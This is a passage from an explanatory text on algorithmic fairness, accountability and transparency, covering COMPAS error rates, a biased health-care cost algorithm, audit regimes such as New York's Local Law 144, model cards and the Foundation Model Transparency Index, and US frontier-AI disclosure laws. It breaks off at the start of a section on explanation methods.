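(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (FPR in one group − FPR in the other)

If defendants labelled high-risk received sentences 12 months longer than those labelled low-risk, ProPublica's error rates imply that black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than white ones. If the difference between the sentences were two months, the gap would shrink to about 13 days, with no change to the score. A court could also use the label to offer help. Chouldechova notes that the US federal courts intend one of their risk scores to be used for reducing risk. False negatives then become the more harmful error,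 since they deprive people of help they need, and in Broward County they were more common among white defendants. This reply depends on how well the alternative intervention works, and a score designer may have no power over sentencing.

The third reply rejects equal error rates as a test of fairness. In the worked example, the tool applied one standard to everybody, and the false positive rates differed only because the groups did. On this view, calibration is the right test, as Flores and colleagues argued about COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues give a good reason to care about calibration. If the same score meant different risks in different groups, a judge would have an incentive to take race into account when reading it. But they also note, in favor of balanced scores, that people in the higher-scoring group who don't reoffend have done nothing to deserve their higher scores.

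Forcing error rates to be equal can also make a system less accurate, even for the group it serves worst. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested a method from Hardt and colleagues that sets a separate threshold for each group to achieve equalised odds. On four prediction tasks using US census survey data, accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both in the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. This is evidence against one method rather than against equal error rates in general, and an auditor following Tomar's own selection rule would have rejected most of the adjusted systems because they lost so much accuracy.

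The case for calibration depends heavily on whether the recorded outcomes are accurate. COMPAS predicts new arrests, and many offences never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. A score could then be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still overstate how much more often that group offends.

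### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

A US health care algorithm showed this problem more clearly. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The researchers also had the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims, which outside researchers rarely get.

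The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for enrolment. At that score, black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8, so they had to be sicker to get the same help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the black share of patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

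The algorithm predicted cost, which its developers used as a stand-in for need. But black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Across the whole sample, black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients, but cost only 12% more.

An auditor who used the developers' own outcome could have missed this. Every formula that contains *Y* takes the recorded outcome as given. If *Y* is cost, a score can be calibrated for both groups and still direct care away from sicker patients. Demographic parity leaves out *Y*, so it cannot account for differences in illness. The average black patient was at the 52nd percentile of the score and the average white patient at the 50th, so comparing average scores would not have revealed the problem.

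Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias with a measure closely related to calibration, but they compared the scores with health instead of cost. The formula could detect the bias once they had chosen the right outcome, which required knowing how unequal access to care affects spending.

Even with the right outcome, these measures are limited because they depend only on the decisions or scores, the outcomes and the groups. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and prove that two situations can produce identical statistics even though they have different causes and people have different intuitions about what is fair in each. To tell the two situations apart, an auditor needs to know where the inputs come from and what they mean.

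### What the model leaves out

Selbst and colleagues argue that such failures come from abstraction, a habit that computer scientists learn early. To make a problem manageable, a programmer describes a system by its inputs and outputs and ignores its surroundings. They argue that this is a mistake when dealing with fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or a workplace, not of the software inside it. They describe five "traps" that result.

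The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system. A vendor might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a limit if the court uses its risk thresholds. But judges often depart from the recommendations, and may depart from them more often for one group. The court can then infer little from the guarantee about who goes to jail. In the portability trap, developers take a tool that was fair in one setting and reuse it in another. Programmers value reusable code, but even two courts in different places can have different concerns about fairness.

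In the formalism trap, researchers treat fairness as if a formula could capture all of it. Mathematics cannot settle which of several conflicting measures to use, and people still argue in politics and the courts about what fairness means. The ripple effect trap is the failure to foresee how a tool will change the organisation that adopts it. For example, judges punish for several reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people off the streets. A risk score measures only the danger, and a judge who sees one in every case may come to give the other reasons less weight.

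The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. A court might want a tool to predict which defendants will fail to appear. Selbst and colleagues ask whether failure to appear is in practice a sign of poverty. If many defendants miss hearings because they cannot afford the journey, paying for their transport might improve attendance more than any prediction would.

The paper supports these arguments with examples and with theories from the sociology of technology, but doesn't measure how often the traps occur. It accepts that nobody can model an entire society, and advises designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge's response, in the system under study. The health care case supports the paper's view that context matters. It is also a reason not to be too pessimistic about technical repairs, because once the researchers understood the context,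 changing what the algorithm predicted could remove much of the harm.

### Language models and open-ended answers

The group measures require a system that makes a decision about a person whose group the auditor knows, and most also require a recorded outcome. A lender can therefore test a language model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals like any other classifier. But an applicant might instead ask a chatbot how to improve their chances of getting a loan. The advice can't be counted as a false positive, whatever happens later, and the applicant may never mention their group, though their name or dialect may suggest it.

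A tester could ask a language model the same question under different names and compare the answers. This adapts a measure that Luo and colleagues list as counterfactual fairness, which requires the outcome to stay the same when only a protected attribute changes. But the answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy or the size of the loan they suggest, so the tester has to decide which differences count. If another language model scores the answers, its biases can affect the result. Some answers should also differ, since good advice about a medicine may depend on whether the person is pregnant.

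Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so testers need to know how much variation to expect by chance. Tomar found a similar problem in fairness audits of classifiers. Rerunning the audit with complete data, but a new random seed and sample, changed which method it recommended in 53.8% of comparisons. Hiding some people's race and sex from the methods under test changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, which could look like a large effect on its own. Testers can run the equivalent check on a chatbot by asking the question twice under the same name. If the advice differs in 30% of pairs with different names and in 28% of pairs with the same name, the names probably have very little effect.

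A single fairness score for a language model is also hard to interpret, because people use the same model for loan advice, job applications and medical questions. This is the portability trap on a much larger scale. Participants in Luo and colleagues' study wanted different measures even within one credit decision, so an average over unrelated tasks is unlikely to match what any one group of users cares about. A lender would learn more by testing its chatbot on the questions its own applicants ask.

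## Accountability, or who must answer to whom

If an auditor's fairness test shows that the lender refuses good borrowers in one group twice as often as in another, the lender can ignore the result unless somebody has the power to demand a response. FAT researchers discuss this power under the term "accountability". Many use a definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who developed it to examine the institutions of the European Union.

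### An actor, a forum and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

This usually happens in three stages. Suppose a financial regulator suspects the lender of ethnic discrimination. The lender is the actor and the regulator is the forum. The lender first has to tell the regulator what it did, so it hands over two years of decisions and its reasons for the 0.9 threshold. The two then debate the lender's conduct. The regulator might ask why the model uses postcodes, and whether the lender ever tried a model without them. Finally, the regulator judges that conduct and may fine the lender or order it to change the model.

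For Bovens, accountability requires that the actor may face consequences, though the forum need not impose any. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone else. An ombudsman who can only criticise the lender is still a forum if the regulator may act on the criticism. A press release from the lender would not count as accountability, because it addresses nobody in particular and nobody can question it. A consultation with local residents before the launch would not count either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

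The lender may have to answer to several forums at once. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones. For the lender, these could be a parliamentary committee, a court, the regulator, the professional body its data scientists belong to, and a consumer group. These forums apply different standards, which Bovens calls "the problem of many eyes". A banking supervisor might object to the risky loans that a consumer group wants the lender to make. Refused applicants can complain, but they usually need a more powerful forum to question the lender on their behalf.

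A forum also has to decide whom to call to account. It can treat the whole organisation as the actor, call on its head to answer, pick any member, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last option the fairest, but outsiders find it hard to discover who did what. The regulator would probably treat the lender as the actor. It could then fine the lender without establishing who set the threshold, but that person might never have to explain why they chose it.

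### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Moral responsibility depends on a person's part in causing harm. A data scientist who knowingly trained the lender's model on biased records is responsible for the result, even if no forum questions them. The chief executive may have to answer for the same model without having seen it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) note in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a forum may choose someone like the chief executive because of their position, money or ability to explain.

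Liability is a legal duty to compensate. The lender could settle an applicant's claim for £5,000 and explain nothing, which would end its liability without making it accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse liability with responsibility, and that focusing only on who must pay misses much of what matters about responsibility.

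Transparency can give information to a forum, but only if one exists. The lender could publish every weight in its model even if nobody had the right to question the lender. *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020), a review of research on algorithmic accountability, adds that knowing how a system works doesn't show why an organisation considered it good enough, or who decided that. According to Wieringa, XAI methods mostly aim to make a system's technical workings visible rather than to justify its use. An explanation of the applicant's 0.89 could therefore help the lender inform the regulator, but the lender would still have to defend its threshold.

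Technical transparency is still useful. *Accountability of Generative AI* (Nakao, 2025) argues that people can answer for a system's output more easily if they can trace how it arose. If even the developers cannot trace an output, nobody can account for how it arose, but the developers can still explain why they released the system, what they tested, and what they did when it failed.

### Why nobody may come forward

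In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it. She later applied them to machine learning in the paper she wrote with Cooper and two others.

The first barrier is the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a computer system that it can be very difficult to establish who caused a failure. Machine learning involves even more people, because different groups may define the task, collect the data, choose a type of model, tune it and monitor it in use. Developers also often start from a model that another company has trained. If the lender's scores are biased, the cause could lie in one or more of these steps. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider finding the cause a solvable technical problem, so a company cannot just declare the cause unknowable.

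Software makers can also dismiss errors as "bugs", an unavoidable hazard of programming. This excuse is more plausible for a learned model, which makes mistakes even when it works as intended. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate. Its developers can say they expected it to be wrong about six patients in every hundred. If it does worse in a clinic, they can call the difference a bug. Misdiagnosed patients would not learn from either answer who decided that 94% accuracy was good enough.

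Blaming the computer is a third barrier. People often accept "the computer did it" as a full explanation and stop looking for a responsible person. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can blame mathematics in the same way, and cite Northpointe's reply to ProPublica that the different measures of fairness were incompatible. The incompatibility is real, but a forum could still have asked Northpointe and the courts to justify their choice of measure.

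The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights over software while disclaiming liability for it in their terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that vendors use trade secrecy to keep out independent auditors, and that makers of autonomous vehicles blame the human driver. They recommend strict liability, under which a company must compensate people for certain harms even if nobody proves fault. This would give the companies best able to prevent harm a reason to do so. Strict liability does less to remedy missing explanations, because a claimant who need not prove fault may never find out what went wrong.

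Wieringa collected 242 articles from 2008 to 2018 and used Bovens's definition to organise the 93 most important. The review divides actors into those who decide on a system, those who develop it and those who use it. How much users can answer for depends on their part in each decision. A loan officer who must approve every refusal can reasonably be required to justify them, while one who can only halt the system has less to explain, and one who never sees the cases has almost nothing to explain. Wieringa also concludes that a forum should examine a system throughout its life. For example, somebody decides early in the process which error rates are acceptable, and the finished software may contain no record of the reasons.

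### Audits, impact assessments and incident reports

Organisations and outsiders have four main ways of producing an account of a system:

| Procedure | Who starts it | Access it needs | What it yields | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The developer, or the organisation that uses the system | Data, code, design records and staff | Findings at each stage of development | Managers, who can change or stop the system |
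| External audit | A regulator, a client, journalists or researchers | Anything from public records to the model itself | An independent report, sometimes public | Regulators and courts; customers and the press through pressure |
| Impact assessment | The organisation that plans the system, sometimes because a law requires it | Plans, test results and the views of people it may affect | A forecast of harms, with safeguards | Whoever approves the project |
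| Incident report | Staff, users or injured people, after a failure | Logs of the system's behaviour and of the staff's decisions | A record of one failure and its likely cause | The organisation, a regulator, and other users of the system |

Internal auditors have the best access to a system, but they are the least independent. They can read the design records and standard documentation and question the person who chose the threshold, but managers may be free to suppress their findings. Cooper and colleagues want an audit at every stage of development rather than a single audit at the end, because this would make it easier to link a harm to the decision that caused it.

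External auditors' findings depend heavily on the information they can access. ProPublica could analyze COMPAS from public records, but Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' medical records to find the bias in the health care algorithm. An outsider with only the lender's decisions could compare approval rates, but could not learn why the lender predicts repayment and ignores the harm of refusing a loan.

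Impact assessments come early enough to prevent harm, but nobody can foresee every way in which an organisation will use a system. In Bovens's terms, an assessment amounts to accountability only if somebody can question it and the organisation may face consequences. Incident reports come after the harm and depend on somebody noticing it. A refused loan applicant cannot see that the lender refuses their group more often, so such discrimination might never lead to a report.

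Audits often change nothing. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Raji and colleagues, 2024) compared audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, consultancies and civil society groups, and found that only some led to accountability, depending on their design and methods and on the institutions around them. One audit that did lead to change tested commercial software that classifies a person's sex from a photograph, and named the companies. A follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), found that all three named companies had released new versions, and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for this group. The comparison covers only five companies and lacks earlier figures for those two, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that bad publicity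 can work as a consequence.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has tried to create such pressure through Local Law 144, which has been in force since July 2023 and covers software that screens candidates for jobs or promotion. It was the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial products, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Employers may use a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

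The required test is narrow. The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and sex that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, so employers can keep using a tool with a poor ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify further problems with the data's reliability, the groups the test includes and the impact ratios themselves. They work for an auditing firm that sells compliance software, so they have a commercial interest in the subject but also direct experience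 of the tests.

Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Of these employers, 267 had open jobs under the city's jurisdiction. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates among these 267, or about 5% and 4%. Most of the audits showed ratios that satisfied the 80% rule. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair, because an employer with a bad result has an obvious reason not to publish it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another early count, which found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

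The other 253 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid them. The students may also have missed some reports. Most importantly, Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law applies only where a tool plays a predominant role in the decision. Each employer therefore decides for itself whether it is accountable under the law, and can publish nothing if it concludes that its managers have the main say. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

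The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among the same companies, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The 17 breaches are only possible ones, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city comply, but the difference suggests that the department was missing many breaches.

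According to the Comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department struggled most with employers who disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Job applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they can hardly complain about it. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore learn least about employers who don't disclose their use of AI.

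In this review the department was the actor and the Comptroller was the forum. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale expected more aggressive enforcement (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026). WilmerHale was describing the department's work in general, though, so this isn't evidence that more employers now publish audits. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

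State lawmakers have proposed a different remedy. Fisher Phillips describes bills that would remove the exemption for tools without a predominant role and allow applicants to sue employers, developers and vendors. A court could then be the forum even if the city did nothing. To sue, applicants would still need to know that an employer had used a tool to assess them.

### Audits of frontier developers in Illinois

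In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so it is too early to know how well they work.

The requirement may be easier to enforce than New York's, because it covers only a few developers, which the state can identify without searching thousands of websites. But an audit of a developer cannot replace an audit of the organisations that use its models, because a developer could pass every test while a lender used its model to refuse loans unfairly.

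### Several suppliers behind one decision

Even when every company commissions an audit, the audits may miss the combined effect of their products. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) addresses this problem in hiring. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer that uses tools from two vendors. The first tool screens CVs and passes 500 men and 420 women, an impact ratio of 0.84. The second scores interviews and passes 200 of these men (40%) and 147 of these women (35%), a ratio of 0.875. Both ratios are above the 0.8 standard, but only 20% of the men and 14.7% of the women pass both stages, an overall ratio of about 0.74. Each vendor can truthfully say that its own tool met the standard, and only the employer can see the overall result.

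Systems built on language models have at least as many suppliers. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability for such systems, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) distinguish four groups: providers, who supply the model; integrators, who build an application around it; deployers, who put it to use; and overseers. The lender deploys its chatbot, but may have bought the application from a software firm that rents the model from an AI company. Any of the three can change the chatbot's behaviour after release, so the system that a regulator inspects may differ from the one that applicants use a week later. According to Nakao, if a system's answers change, a firm without access to the model may be unable to tell whether the cause was its own new instructions or an unannounced update.

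One solution is to make the lender answer to applicants and regulators for the whole system, and leave it to recover its losses from its suppliers. Applicants would not have to work out which company in the supply chain was responsible, and the lender would have a reason to demand records and notice of updates in its contracts. This would work less well if the lender were too small to bargain with a large AI company.

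Chaturvedi and colleagues also found that much of the literature calls for human oversight without saying who should review an output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. A loan officer with two minutes per case and no power to reverse a refusal would formally meet the requirements of many of these proposals. The studies had no common measures of oversight or redress, and most did not test the mechanisms they recommended.

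### When software agents act

Software agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, complicate accountability further because one agent may rely on another's work. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what an agent would need in order to give accounts to people and other agents, and to demand accounts from them. If the lender's agent asked another firm's agent for an applicant's income and received the wrong figure, it could demand an explanation, learn that the other agent had read an old payslip, and ask it to check dates in future. Each agent would have to recognise when it might have to give an account, and keep the information it would need.

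Cranefield and Oren see accountability mainly as a way to control agents and help them improve. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. This holds only if its designers gave it goals that a sanction would affect. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not present a tested system.

The proposal is also in tension with Nissenbaum's warning about blaming the computer. An agent may be able to correct a refusal, but it has no money of its own to compensate the applicant, and in Cooper and colleagues' view it cannot bear moral blame. The two positions are compatible if agents' accounts of their decisions serve as evidence and a person or company still faces the consequences. The lender's regulator would then need a way to check whether the agent's account was true, such as a log the agent could not alter.

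## Transparency as disclosure about data, models and organisations

A regulator needs information about the scoring system before it can question the lender, and the lender holds almost all of it. Some of this information concerns the model's workings, such as its code, its weights or a readable scoring rule. Some concerns how the lender made the model, including which records it used, how it tested the result, and where it expects the model to make mistakes. The rest concerns the lender's conduct, such as which loans it uses the score for, who chose the 0.9 threshold, and how often loan officers override a refusal. A general promise of transparency commits the lender to very little, because it can be open about its code and secretive about its conduct, or the reverse.

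### Three sources of opacity

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity, using credit scoring as one of its examples. A company or state may keep a system secret on purpose. People may lack the technical knowledge to read it. Even experts may struggle to follow it because of the nature of machine learning and the scale at which organisations apply it.

If the obstacle is the lender's secrecy, the lender can remove it by publishing the code. An applicant who cannot read code needs a plain-language summary, or a consumer group with an expert who can read the code for them. If the model is too complex even for the expert, the lender needs an interpretable model or a post hoc explanation. It could also publish test results, such as a table of error rates, which show what the model does without requiring anyone to understand how it works.

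The lender's conduct, by contrast, is rarely hard to understand. Somebody chose 0.9 and could briefly explain why. If the public doesn't know the reason, either the lender is keeping it secret or nobody wrote it down. A duty to publish can solve only the first problem.

### Datasheets and model cards

FAT researchers have designed standard documents for recording how a model was made. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which record why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and which uses suit it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which *MetaGAI* (2026) summarises as covering a model's intended use, test conditions, performance and limitations. The model card template, reproduced in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), also covers unintended uses, decision thresholds, and the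 groups or conditions across which performance might vary.

The lender's two documents might include these entries:

| Document | Heading | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Contents | 50,000 past loans, with income, debts, years in current job, postcode and whether the borrower repaid |
| Datasheet | Collection | The lender's own loans from 2014 to 2020; no outcomes for refused applicants |
| Model card | Model details | Random forest, version 3 |
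| Model card | Intended use | Personal loans of up to £2,000; not mortgages or business loans |
| Model card | Factors | Tested by sex and age; the lender does not record ethnicity |
| Model card | Evaluation data | 5,000 loans from 2021 |
| Model card | Metrics | Of borrowers who repaid, 10% of men and 14% of women scored below the 0.9 threshold |

A regulator could learn from these few lines that the model is harder on women who would repay than on men who would, and that the lender uses postcodes without having checked for differences by ethnicity. But the regulator could not tell who accepted the 14% figure, or whether the lender has started to use the model for mortgages anyway.

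Developers often leave such documents blank. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. In July 2022, only 21,902 of its 55,280 models (40%) and 1,925 of its 6,758 datasets (28%) had a card with anything in it, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Writing cards may also benefit developers. In an experiment reported in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads.

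Developers are also selective about what they document. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest recent study. It used a program to convert the public documentation of 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, into machine-readable inventories. The program found a licence for 73% of the models, dataset names for 39%, technical limitations for 17%, an assessment of safety risks for 10% and a statement of intended use for none. Intended use is a standard heading in model cards, so the program probably failed to recognise these statements, and it may have missed other information too. Comparisons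 within the sample are a little safer. The program found limitations for 49% of the models that named a dataset and linked to a research paper, but for only 7% of those that did neither.

Erfan and colleagues also found that almost every inventory had a description, but only 211 had one that went beyond placeholder text. Most of these studies measure documentation by counting filled fields, and this result is a good reason not to, even allowing for mistakes by the program.

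A complete card is still the developer's own account. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found models performed differently when other organisations used them than their developers had claimed. A regulator that relied on the lender's card would have to trust the 14% figure or repeat the test.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

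The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 "upstream" indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use and the company's policies.

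Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two team members scored every indicator independently, agreed on 89.4% of their decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond with corrections and further disclosures, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
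|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed most about their usage policies, the release of their models and the safeguards they offer to customers. They earned 15% of the points for describing the properties of their training data and 25% for describing how people use their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good test result comes from memorised answers.

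The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several others stricter. The group of companies also changed. In 2024 every company wrote its own report. In 2025 only some did, and they scored about twice as high as the others.

There is also better evidence that some companies now disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing supplier, but neither did so in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much each company values it, since the market neither forces nor prevents disclosure.

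The score measures whether a company discloses information, not whether it behaves well, so a developer that reports high carbon emissions earns the same point as one that reports low emissions. Since 2025, a developer can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that holds it, and it can usually earn one by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. A developer with a score of 95 may therefore have given the public less information than the score suggests. The scorers work from documents and do not inspect the companies' data or computers. The score covers only the developer, not the organisations that use its models.

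### Seeing a system and governing it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Several of them undermine the assumption, behind many calls for transparency, that people who can observe a system will understand it and that people who understand it will be able to govern it.

Observation can fail because there is too much to observe. An organisation that has to share its records can print them on hundreds of reams of paper and leave investigators to find the important page. Systems also change, so observations go out of date.

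Being able to observe a system does not always mean understanding it. When Google's photo app labelled black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system but couldn't say precisely where the problem arose.

Even people who understand a system may be unable to change it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, which trade in personal information and have so far survived repeated calls for transparency. They also object that the ideal of transparency leaves too much work to individuals. The refused applicant would have to find the lender's model card, interpret it and go to another lender, which helps only if that lender is more open and willing to lend. *Transparent to whom?* similarly argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

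Ananny and Crawford accept that access to code may sometimes be necessary. But they propose looking across a system, at how its people, data, software and institutions work together, instead of only inside it. For the lender, this would mean examining the loan officers' overrides and the complaints procedure as well as the model.

Public disclosure sometimes leads to change, as when three companies improved their face-analysis software after an audit named them. The auditors did not need to see inside the software, which fits the argument that looking inside matters less than people assume. The case also suggests that disclosing one well-chosen fact can be enough to prompt change, even without a study of the whole system.

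Publicity has achieved much less with training data. The Index has reported since 2023 that companies disclose very little about it, and it was still among the least transparent subjects in 2025. One likely reason is that disclosure is riskier for these companies. The face-analysis companies could fix a specific defect and advertise the improvement, whereas a developer that lists its training data may help copyright holders to sue it, and a low score in an index probably does it less harm. Wan and colleagues expect more from the EU AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that disclosure works best when it identifies a problem that the organisation can fix without much harm to itself, and when somebody can penalise the organisation for ignoring it.

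### The costs of disclosure

Organisations also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. The lender could not publish its 50,000 loan records without exposing its borrowers. Deleting the names might not protect them, because a postcode, an income and the length of time in a job can be enough to identify someone. Privacy can also conflict with fairness testing, since the lender would have to collect data on ethnicity to publish error rates by ethnic group.

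Disclosure can also let applicants game the model. If they knew that three years in the same job raised their score, some would falsely claim three years. How much this matters depends on the input. An applicant who pays off a debt to raise their score has also become a safer borrower, and the lender can check the debt with a credit agency. Gaming is therefore a better argument for secrecy about easily faked inputs than about the whole model.

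Companies rely most heavily on trade secrecy to justify withholding information. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and that details of its training data could help attackers corrupt that data. IBM, however, earned every upstream point and still sells its models. This shows that full disclosure is possible, but not that every company would lose as little by it. IBM sells to businesses, which may want assurances about training data, and it put the total cost of its model at only about $10 million. The developers thought to use the most computing power are also the most secretive about it.

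Much of this conflict disappears if different people receive different information. The lender could publish its error rates, tell each refused applicant why they were refused, and show the regulator its full records in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the regulator to read them.

### What California and New York require

Two US states have passed laws requiring some disclosure from frontier developers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold New York copied from California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

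These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all of this in a model card. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years.

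A developer can meet these disclosure duties with fairly little detail. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

FAT researchers first wanted to know whether a classifier discriminates, whether people can interpret it, and whether outsiders can test it. The RAISE Act, by contrast, does not require a developer to describe its training data or to report error rates by sex or race, both of which belong in a model card. It also does not apply to a lender whose credit model is far too small to count as a frontier model.

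Unlike voluntary datasheets and model cards, however, the Act's disclosure requirements are backed by penalties. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Members of the public can report safety incidents to the state, but the Act gives them no right to sue.

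## How explanation methods work and how they are tested

A lender could publish its error rates, its model card and every weight in its model, and the applicant who scored 0.89 might still not know why. XAI researchers have developed many methods for answering that question. For models that score or classify people, most belong to one of four families:

| Family | What the method needs | What it does | What the applicant gets |
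|---|---|---|---|
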